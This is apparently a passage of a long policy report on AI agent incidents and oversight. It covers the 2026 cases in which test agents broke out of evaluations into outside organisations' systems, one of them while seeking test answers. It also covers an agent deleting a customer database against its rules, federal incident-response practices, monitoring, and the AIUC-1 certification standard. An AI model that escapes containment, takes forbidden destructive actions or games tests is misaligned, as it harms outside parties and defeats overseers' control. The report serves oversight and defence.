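The number of incidents can rise because people are using agents much more, even if the agents are not getting more dangerous. Trout and colleagues tried to correct for this with an index that compares incidents with use, modeled on road deaths per mile driven.

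They measured incidents as the average of four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over such systems, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as harmful content and banned accounts. Their measure of use averages the numbers of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. They set each series to 1 for 2023 where data existed. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to

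3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.196,

or about a fifth of the 2023 level.

The result does not depend on any one source. When the researchers left out each series in turn, the ratio for 2025 ranged from 11 to 31 percent of its starting value. When they also left out pairs, it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the companies' own figures, which are largely missing for 2023.

These checks can't correct a bias that the sources share. An agent wiping a database may stop being news once it has happened many times. Suppose the sources captured 10 percent of all incidents in 2023 and only 2 percent in 2025. Then actual incidents would have grown almost exactly as fast as use, but the index would still show a fall of 80 percent. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing and call their conclusion directional rather than definitive. The companies' figures may err the other way, since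 a firm that looks harder for misuse will find more of it.

A more basic limitation is that the index mostly measures things other than deployed agents. Its lawsuits include copyright disputes, and its usage counts come largely from consumers chatting with a model. More chats raise the usage total without touching anyone's database. A firm therefore can't use the index to judge whether giving an agent access to live systems is safer than it was two years ago. The index also counts incidents without weighting them by the size of the loss, so it wouldn't show a trend toward fewer but larger losses.

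A better measure would divide harmful deletions by the number of tasks in which an agent could change a live system. The anaesthesia project couldn't calculate such a rate either, because it had thousands of claims but no count of anaesthetics. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their incident data and governments to require reports of severe cases, but both steps would improve only the count of harmful incidents. The companies that run the agents and the servers would have to supply the number of tasks, and some may not be able to. Railway's system, for example, handled the PocketOS deletion exactly as it would have handled one from a person or a script.

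## Agents that broke into real systems during tests, and the federal practices of October 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The organisations whose computers were broken into had no part in the tests and no say over the precautions, unlike the people who lost data to coding agents they had chosen to use.

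Developers run such tests to learn how well a model can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model must break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of text. Developers usually switch off the safeguards that stop a model from hacking, because they can't measure the ability of a model that refuses to try. Safety then depends on keeping the model inside the simulation.

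### The disclosures from July to September 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an intruder had got into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI identified the intruder as its own models, which had escaped from an internal test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and that the company called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". According to the programmer Willison (2026), the models were trying to get the answers to the test.

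The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which that company has since fixed. Fortune (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not name the software in its own account, and argues that the public needs more detail from every organisation involved. OpenAI's first post was also vague about the models. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and a more capable unreleased model. For about a week, customers could not tell whether a product they were using had taken part. OpenAI later said that none of the models that attacked Hugging Face had been meant for public release.

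Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during tests run with the help of an outside partner, Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between the two companies that left the test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The earliest case dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

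By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In an assessment of all four, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A correct network setting would have prevented the intrusions whatever the models believed, and a more cautious model might also have stopped when it saw signs that the target was real.

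The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions there. A network setting would not have helped, because the access was intentional. Anthropic does not include this case among its four.

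Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had done the same, and The Indian Express reported three victims in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, cites cybersecurity experts who said that the AI companies' test environments had lacked both technical controls and outside monitoring.

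*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack* (Ortutay, 2026) records two further disclosures. On September 25 OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Three days later the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. Transluce said the tactics matched other activity from about the same time that it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

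### How much harm the agents did

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained wider privileges and moved through the company's internal systems. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. In one of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which could have put people unconnected with the intended target at risk. The Canadian government, however, found no sign that its systems had been compromised.

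Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found intrusions in six, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organisation. This rate is better than any available for deleted databases, because Anthropic could count its runs. But it probably makes the models look safer than they were, since a run with no working route to the internet could not have ended in an intrusion. If, for example, only 600 runs had a working route, the rate among those would have been one in 100.

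Nobody knows how many other agents escaped. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there could have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because nearly four months passed between the first attempt on the Canadian site and Transluce's report of it, and Anthropic might not have looked for its own cases if OpenAI had not disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

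These tests are limited evidence about agents in ordinary use, because the developers had turned off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. In a technical report on the attack, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was checking its own guardrails against an attack it already knew about, and detection prevents harm only if someone or something stops the agent in time. The misconfiguration at Anthropic is more relevant to deployers, since PocketOS had also believed that its agent could reach less than it could.

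### What the federal practices cover

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with such events. Their document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. Johnson calls this the government's now-preferred term, and the NIST centre that helped write the practices has it in its name. The agencies define an SI agent system much as NIST described AI agents in January, and the new term doesn't imply that the systems are cleverer than people.

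The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that they apply especially to work with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies write only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, but in a press release four days later, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses SI to adopt them.

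The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the agent's task or keep people in charge of it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A *control near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

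This definition doesn't require harm, unlike the OECD's definition of an AI incident. If an agent made the failed attempts on the Canadian site without instructions and against its operator's rules, they would be a control incident under the agencies' definition but only a hazard under the OECD's. The PocketOS deletion would also be a control incident, since nobody had asked for it and the agent's rules prohibited it. But if an attacker hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. An organisation that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss one of the main ways deployed agents can cause losses.

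The NSA's press release describes control incidents differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Under that wording, an agent that disabled its own monitor during a test might not count as an incident if nothing outside the test changed, but an agent that obeyed a malicious email probably would. Two companies following different descriptions in good faith could report different numbers of incidents.

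### Whether the agencies were responding to the summer's intrusions

Neither the agencies' introduction nor the NSA's press release names a company. Johnson, however, presents the practices as a response to the events at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and follows that list with a quotation from the agencies about "these incidents". In the agencies' document, the phrase refers to incidents that "might occur" during training and evaluation.

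Federal work on the subject had also begun before the attack on Hugging Face. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May 14 meeting with more than 400 participants, which NIST held because of a directive in the White House's AI plan of July 2025. The agencies would probably have written some guidance anyway, but the emphasis on agents under test, and on what to do when one reaches an outside party, fits the summer's events too closely to be a coincidence. One of the agencies' examples of a control incident is an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, much as in Anthropic's cases.

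The table sets each practice beside the event it seems most relevant to. The agencies do not make these matches themselves.

| Stage | Practice | Related event |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from tests |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | OpenAI planned to centralise its incident response after the attack |
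| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Anthropic found an April intrusion in July |
| Detect | 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Developers relied mostly on AI to watch AI |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and keeping evidence | Anthropic could search 141,006 stored runs |
| Respond | 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Anthropic found its cases too late to stop them |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before resuming | OpenAI planned regular automated security tests |
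| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | OpenAI identified its models five days after Hugging Face's announcement |
| Report | 9. Notifying government | OpenAI briefed Canadian officials |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts |

The technical controls would have made the most difference. Practice 1 calls for least privilege and for sending an agent's network traffic only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Either measure, properly set up, should have kept Anthropic's models away from real companies. OpenAI's case was harder, because a list of approved addresses doesn't reveal an unknown flaw in a supplier's software. The agencies advise organisations in such cases to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, to test the controls before relying on them, and to be able to cut an agent off quickly.

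Practice 1 also calls for clear instructions about the limits of the task. Anthropic's cases show that such instructions can achieve little on their own, since its models had clear but incorrect information about their surroundings.

The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI for this because the volume of records is so large. If a person spent ten minutes on each run that Anthropic reviewed, the job would take about 23,500 hours, or 13 years of full-time work. People can still check samples and the cases that the AI monitor flags, and a network block works without anyone reading the records. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, also favoured a mix of human oversight, technical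 controls and AI.

Some of the practices would be much easier for an inspector to check than others. Two competent inspectors could agree on whether a test network allows traffic to unlisted addresses, but they might disagree about whether a company follows "good engineering practices". The advice to use a strict list of addresses "where possible" also lets a company claim that it wasn't possible. Such wording makes the document more like the New York insurers' rules of 1881, which required "approved" insulation without a test for it, than the code of 1897.

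The agencies also want each organisation to score the severity of its incidents, but they leave a common scale for future work. Until one exists, Google may rate an incident "severe" that Meta would rate "moderate". NIST lists sharing incident information among its next tasks, and it will have trouble pooling the companies' records unless they use the same scale.

### The objection that victims get too little

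Ariel Parnes argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (TechRadar, December 3, 2026) that the practices leave the victims of such attacks dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, an incident-response company that could gain business if firms worried more about being victims, but the criticism still deserves an answer.

Under practice 2, developers should set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents, and under practice 8 they should coordinate with those outsiders. The definition of a control incident also includes harm to outside parties. With a working channel, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI directly whether OpenAI's models were responsible.

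That would help only a victim who already suspected a particular developer. Hugging Face saw an intruder on its network, and nothing required the intruder to identify itself. Transluce studied the attempts on the Canadian site and still would not attribute them to OpenAI with confidence. Victims need the developer to search its own records and contact them, but they have no right to demand either because the practices are voluntary. Parnes is right that victims remain exposed, although guidance for developers could not have solved the whole problem.

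In a checklist for potential victims, SANS, which trains security professionals, asks firms whether their plans cover a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their customers. It also asks what a firm would do if its AI provider refused to handle the evidence during an incident. Safeguards against hacking can cause such a refusal, because a victim investigating an attack has to work with the attacker's code.

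The provisions for notifying the government are also weak. Practice 9 is voluntary, and the 2022 law that was to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks still had no final rule in November 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was awaiting White House review and that CISA had meanwhile added more technical detail to its incident reporting form. A developer that told nobody about an intrusion would be ignoring the October practices but would face no penalty under them. CPSC also had no rule for hoverboards when it wrote to their makers in 2016, but it could threaten recalls and seizures.

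### Inspectors inside the AI companies

Practice 2 also recommends working with independent auditors and evaluators. Anthropic had already announced in September that METR would investigate its four incidents. METR could read transcripts from both within and outside the period of the incidents, and could talk to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks unless both sides agreed to extend it.

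Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI that determines what the assessor may see. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A long delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning about a model is much less useful after customers have started using the model.

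Both arrangements give outsiders information they could not otherwise get. Transluce found the Canadian attempts from outside and could not establish who was responsible, whereas an assessor with access to a developer's logs might have settled the question in a day. But an assessor that depends on a company's permission could lose its access by embarrassing the company. Anthropic's agreement on the four incidents could have created that kind of pressure, because it had a short term and could be extended by mutual consent. The ban on vetoes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

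Critics whom Johnson cites think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few little-known nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. The concern about relying on so few groups is reasonable, since METR now works inside both companies and a mistake in its methods could affect both. But investigating these incidents takes two kinds of expertise. A conventional security firm would mainly know how an intruder got from one computer to another, while explaining why a model went on attacking when it had evidence that the target was real is closer to METR's usual work.

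Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but less authority. Bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and they generally keep their findings confidential. METR can publish its findings, but the company decides whether to stop a test or hold back a model. The federal practices of October 2026 also leave such decisions to companies, calling for executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. In September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

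In this respect the embedded assessors are more like the engineers of the Manchester Steam Users' Association, who could only advise, than like California's boiler inspectors after 1917, whose findings could lead the state to shut down a boiler. The assessors can also warn the public, which the Manchester engineers seldom did, but a warning changes a company's behaviour only if customers, insurers or officials act on it.

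Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on July 23 and cited the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when these happened outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it, and the secretary could have learned of it only when the public did.

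## AIUC-1 and the other written standards for AI agents

The federal practices of October 2026 mainly concern developers who train and test highly capable agents. A bank that wants to buy a customer-service agent instead needs a list of requirements that an outsider can check the agent against. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched such a list, AIUC-1, in July 2025.

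Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC raised $15 million. Its founders include Rune Kvist, who had worked at Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR. Kvist compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security audit that software companies show to corporate customers. He expected agents that passed AIUC-1 to get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do.

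### The six areas

In July 2026 AIUC sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes the edition of AIUC-1 dated July 15, 2026, which has 51 requirements.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data according to its task |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test resistance to prompt injection |
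| Safety | 12 | Prevent answers outside the agent's job, such as medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from misusing its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | Prevent people from using the agent for cyberattacks |

Each requirement is a sentence or two long. AIUC lists controls under each one, some of which a firm "should" have and others it "may" have. At least five requirements are optional, including those for continuous monitoring and for letting users pause or stop the agent. Others apply only to certain agents, depending on what the agent can do and where it works. A certificate therefore doesn't mean that an agent met all 51 requirements.

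Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers try to get the agent to follow malicious instructions, give harmful or off-topic answers, invent facts and misuse its tools. AIUC gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The firm first shows that the agent can call only approved tools and can't exceed a set amount or number of transactions. A tester then tries to make it pay an unauthorized refund.

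### An invented answer, from threat to test

Language models sometimes confidently state false things, which is known as hallucination. An AI customer-service agent might invent a refund policy, and a customer might spend money because of it. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which restates the standard's January 2026 edition, lists misinformation and financial loss among the dangers that the reliability requirements address.

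Requirement D001 requires the firm to have safeguards against invented answers. The firm should use whatever fact-checking tools are available, flag uncertain answers, and require citations for factual claims. It may also show users how uncertain an answer is. Under D002, the firm must appoint qualified outsiders, keep records of their independence, have them test for invented answers every quarter, and document the results and any fixes. E003 also requires a plan for an invented answer that costs customers a substantial amount, with someone responsible for carrying it out.

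None of these requirements sets an acceptable error rate, whereas the electrical code of 1897 set a pass mark for insulation. D002 specifies who should test and how often, but the scope and method depend on the firm's own list of risks. Unless AIUC applies a common threshold in practice, two agents could pass tests of very different difficulty.

The number of test questions also matters. If an agent invents an answer in one of every 1,000 conversations, a test of 300 conversations would miss the fault about three times in four, and a test of 3,000 about one time in 20. A firm that used the agent for 100,000 conversations a month would give out about 100 invented answers. The notes to the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, mention thousands of simulated attacks, which is about the right number for finding a fault this rare. But questions designed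 to trick an agent may produce more errors than ordinary customers' questions, or different ones, so the error rate in a test can't be taken as the error rate in use.

### The requirements for coding agents

The January edition had 49 requirements. By July AIUC had added A008, on passwords and other secrets, and B010, on the safety of code that an agent writes. The additions respond to a change described in *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), a post that the app-building company Lovable wrote with AIUC in May. Teams without programmers now build and release applications by describing what they want. These users are unlikely to spot a security flaw in the code, so the agent has to write safe code without being asked.

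One of B010's examples is that agents should use *parameterised queries* by default when they write code that queries a database. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the user's text separately, and the database treats the text only as data. If a program instead pastes whatever a visitor types into a web page's name field into the command, a visitor who types part of a command may be able to read or delete other customers' records. An inspector could check whether an agent does this by asking it for several small applications and reading the queries, which makes B010 much easier to verify than a general instruction to write secure code.

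Another example is that the agent should confirm that a software package exists before using it. Models sometimes make up package names, and an attacker who notices can publish malicious code under one of those names.

B010 covers the code an agent writes, but PocketOS lost its database because of a command the agent ran. That danger falls under B006, which limits an agent to approved systems, and D003, which limits it to approved functions. An agent that fully met both requirements should not have been able to delete PocketOS's disk, since nobody had approved that action.

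### AIUC-1 beside the accidents of 2025 and 2026

The PocketOS deletion happened in April 2026, between the two editions, and involved a token that the agent had found in an ordinary file. Under A008, a platform should now keep its users' credentials in a protected store and limit each one to the tool and session that need it. Most of A008, however, concerns secrets that users paste into prompts or that end up in generated code, so the accident may not have led to this requirement. None of the 51 requirements mentions an incident. AIUC could use its published changelog to name the accident behind each new requirement, so that engineers could judge whether the remedy fits.

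AIUC-1 covers some of the precautions that Replit, Amazon and Railway chose better than others.

| Precaution | AIUC-1, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Running the agent's code in an enclosed environment is a "may" |
| Least privilege | Limits on data, systems and tools are "shoulds" |
| Approval of risky actions | Human approval of sensitive tool use is optional |
| Recovery after a deletion | No requirement mentions backups or delayed deletion |
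| Logs | Required where the law and contracts permit |

The gap on recovery is the most surprising, because a delay or an independent backup works even when every other precaution has failed. AIUC-1 requires failure plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and invented answers, but an agent deleting a database by mistake doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

AIUC also recommended more to the Financial Stability Board than it requires in its own standard. It told the board that every agent should have a unique identity and that staff should be able to pause an agent or revoke its access. Under AIUC-1, firms "may" give agents a unique identity but don't have to, and the requirement about pausing and stopping agents is optional. An agent that can delete data or move money is dangerous in any firm, though banks arguably need stricter rules than most. AIUC could make these measures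 compulsory for all such agents without burdening simpler ones.

### Who tests, who certifies and who profits

An outside auditor first examines the firm's controls, including its policies, code and records. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The full audit happens every year, and the technical tests every quarter. Schellman was the first auditor. BSI, the British standards body, now also audits firms' policies and operating controls under the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

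AIUC decides which auditors are qualified, whereas separate accreditation bodies check the firms that issue certificates for ISO standards, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, points out that AIUC also writes the requirements and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The closest precedent Zeltser finds is the credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

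AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a better answer than a rating agency could have given, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. According to the podcast notes, the insurance goes through Lloyd's of London. If Lloyd's insurers pay most of the claims while AIUC earns a fee on every policy and certificate, AIUC could still profit from lenient certificates. When a certified firm buys no insurance, AIUC risks only its reputation.

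AIUC could answer the objection by publishing its share of the losses, the proportion of applicants that fail, and how often certified agents later fail a quarterly test. It has at least acknowledged its commercial interest. It also warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few testers or methods could give many firms false confidence at the same time.

The vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Zeltser fears that they will compete by offering quick, easy audits, as some have with SOC 2. The answer in the podcast notes is that an agent either passes the simulated attacks or doesn't. This is a good answer for the parts of AIUC-1 that AIUC tests itself, since a lenient auditor can't change the result, but it doesn't address requirements that a firm can satisfy with documentation alone. The two requirements on society, for instance, let a firm "implement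 or document" its guardrails.

The vendor also decides what to submit. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company with five agents could certify the safest one and advertise the certificate on its home page. He advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model version and data the audit covered.

### What happens when the agent changes

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a firm should reassess an agent after any important change, including changes to its underlying model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory or spending limits. A firm need not repeat the whole assessment if it can show that the change did not affect the rest of the system.

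AIUC-1 itself is less definite, because it lets the firm decide which changes need formal approval. The firm must write down those changes, name someone responsible for each kind, and test the system before releasing one. If it treats a new model version as routine, nobody outside the firm has to examine the agent until the next quarterly test, up to three months later. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold between annual audits, and a customer might be trusting the agent with work that the auditor never considered.

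The customer can also widen the agent's permissions after the audit, and AIUC acknowledges that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has set the agent up properly. A document listing which safeguards the vendor supplies and which the customer must add would help, but it is optional under AIUC-1.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, which raises the opposite worry, that auditors won't keep up. The changes in the first half of 2026 look manageable. AIUC merged two requirements into others early in the year, added two and reworded several. A certificate from January might not cover A008 or B010, so a buyer comparing two certified agents in August would need to know which edition each had met. Users of the electrical code have the same problem, but with far fewer editions.

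Frequent revision doesn't guarantee that everything is current either. The July 2026 text still gives the 2023 edition of a NIST document as its example of a list of possible attacks, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition elsewhere in the same submission.

### ISO 42001, NIST's framework and STAR for AI

Three other documents compete for the attention of firms that use AI. None began as a standard for agents.

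| | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A private company | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | US government agency | Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit |
| Revision | Quarterly | Published in 2023, with ISO's usual review every five years | Published in 2023, with a companion guide that NIST updates about twice a year | Control list 1.0 in 2025 and 1.1 in 2026 |
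| Detail | 51 requirements for an agent | Requirements for managing AI across an organisation | Outcomes for an organisation to aim at | More than 240 control objectives in 18 areas |
| Testing | Simulated attacks on the agent | Audit of the management system | Left to the organisation | Review of the organisation's controls |
| Certificate | From AIUC | From accredited certification bodies | None | From the Alliance's programme |

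ISO 42001 requires an organisation to have a *management system* for AI: policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a way to correct mistakes. FSI Agent Governance Framework's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Crosswalk* identifies clauses 4 to 10 as the part auditors certify against. A reader can learn a good deal about the organisation from its certification, but little about any one agent. A firm could in principle hold the certificate while running an agent with an unrestricted token, as long as it had assessed and accepted the risk under its own procedures.

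NIST's framework is free guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It overlaps heavily with ISO 42001. When NIST compared the framework with the standard's final draft, it matched its own advice on regularly reviewing a firm's risk management with ISO's clauses on assessing and treating risks. Both documents are about how an organisation makes decisions, so Zeltser suggests that buyers look for ISO 42001 to cover the organisation together with AIUC-1 to cover the agent.

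The AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance's list of controls, is more specific and divides the work among the companies involved. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) advises companies that build applications on someone else's model and makes them responsible for the controls in what they build. STAR, the Alliance's older programme, publishes cloud providers' self-assessments and outside audits in a registry that customers can search. *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025) set out a plan to combine the matrix with ISO 42001 in a certification called STAR for AI 42001.

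The issuers have also written tables that match one document's requirements to another's. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* (2025), for example, was a draft meant to help firms with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the Alliance's requirements. The booklet that compared five electrical codes in 1896 served a similar purpose, but the delegates who used it went on to write a single code. Matching tables save firms from collecting the same evidence twice, but they may also weaken the pressure to agree on one standard, because they make it easier to live with several.

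OWASP, a nonprofit whose volunteers publish free advice on software security, issued its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The risks on the list include attackers redirecting an agent's goal, agents misusing their tools, and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. The list includes advice on prevention but has no pass mark or certificate, so it is closer to a practitioner norm than to a standard. AIUC has matched its requirements to the list, which gives OWASP's volunteers some influence over what auditors check.

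AIUC-1 also draws on practitioners, but AIUC makes the final decisions. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, lists Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the members. It attributes the standard to an "AI Use Case Consortium", whereas AIUC says it develops AIUC-1 itself. Large buyers who only advise AIUC have less control over the standard than the associations whose delegates voted on the electrical code in 1897 had over that code.

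### NIST's agent standards initiative

In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry to develop technical standards for agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected the initiative to focus on security, identity, testing and ways for different companies' agents to work together. Besides the request for information on agent security, NIST scheduled April sessions where banks, hospitals and schools could describe what was keeping them from using AI.

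A separate NIST centre published a concept paper on agent identity and took comments until April 2. Companies often let an agent work through an employee's account or a shared token. The receiving system then can't distinguish the agent from a person, and the company can't cut off the agent without also cutting off everyone else who uses that account. An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than its user, and the logs show which actions it took. The centre proposed to demonstrate how companies could do this with existing identity standards.

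If the PocketOS agent had needed to identify itself, Railway could have delayed deletions by agents without slowing down anyone else. This would have worked only if Railway also rejected old tokens that carried no identity.

The identity work had produced design principles by October 27, when NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and gives ways to reduce the damage, with a new index for attacks on agents. The draft sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Comments close on December 18.

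NIST intends the draft to give later standards a common vocabulary, which insurers would also need in order to pool their records. In its first ten months, the initiative has produced questions, principles and definitions, but no requirement that an inspector could use to pass or fail an agent. AIUC has already published such requirements, partly because a company doesn't need a public comment period and can correct a mistake the next quarter. NIST's slower procedure lets competitors and critics object before a text is final. Pillsbury expects NIST's work to influence government purchasing and bank supervision even though it isn't binding.

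### The proposal to copy Underwriters Laboratories

Kvist presented AIUC as part of a tradition that includes Underwriters Laboratories and the crash tests that car insurers developed. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he told Goldman. He thought regulation from above was hard to get right and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary promises.

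Trout and colleagues want advisory bodies to write detailed standards for agents, as Underwriters Laboratories did for electrical goods, and to accredit the auditors. Insurers would consider an applicant's audit when deciding whether to offer cover, and reinsurers would encourage insurers to recognise particular standards, perhaps as a minimum condition for cover. Government guidance and purchasing rules would then refer to the standards that worked.

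The plan would reduce duplicated work. Corporate buyers now send vendors long security questionnaires, and according to the podcast notes, AIUC's 100-page audit report replaces about 70 percent of this correspondence. That figure comes from people who sell the audit, but the report plausibly does reduce the correspondence.

Merrill's laboratory had insurers' support but sold no insurance, so competing insurers could all rely on its label. An insurer that relied on AIUC-1, by contrast, would be relying on a company that also arranges policies. The blueprint by Trout and colleagues would have advisory bodies set standards and insurers underwrite policies, although its lead author works for AIUC, which does both. AIUC could move closer to that plan by handing the standard and the accreditation of auditors to a separate nonprofit, as UL has separated writing standards from its testing business.

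The factory inspections would be harder to copy. An agent's software may be identical for every customer, but the permissions each customer grants vary. The equivalent of a factory visit would be a regular check of those permissions in the customer's own systems, which quarterly tests of the vendor's agent can't provide.

### Whether certified agents cause fewer losses

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC says that assurance does not guarantee safety, and it does not claim that certified agents cause fewer losses. A reduction in losses would be hard to prove so soon. If 2 percent of uncertified agents caused a serious insurance claim each year and certification halved that risk, a researcher would need to observe about 2,300 certified agents and 2,300 uncertified ones for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

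The certified and uncertified agents would also have to be similar in other respects. Vendors that apply for a certificate are probably more careful than average, so their agents might cause fewer losses even if the audit changed nothing. A more informative study would follow the same agents before and after certification, or compare vendors that passed with applicants still waiting for an audit.

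AIUC could begin with a smaller study of its own customers. It has their quarterly test results and may also see the claims of those who buy insurance through it. If agents that did badly on the tests for tool misuse later produced more claims for it, the tests would be measuring a real risk, and AIUC would know which requirements to tighten. If the results and the claims were unrelated, a buyer could learn little about the risk from a high score.

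## How insurers cover, exclude and price AI agents

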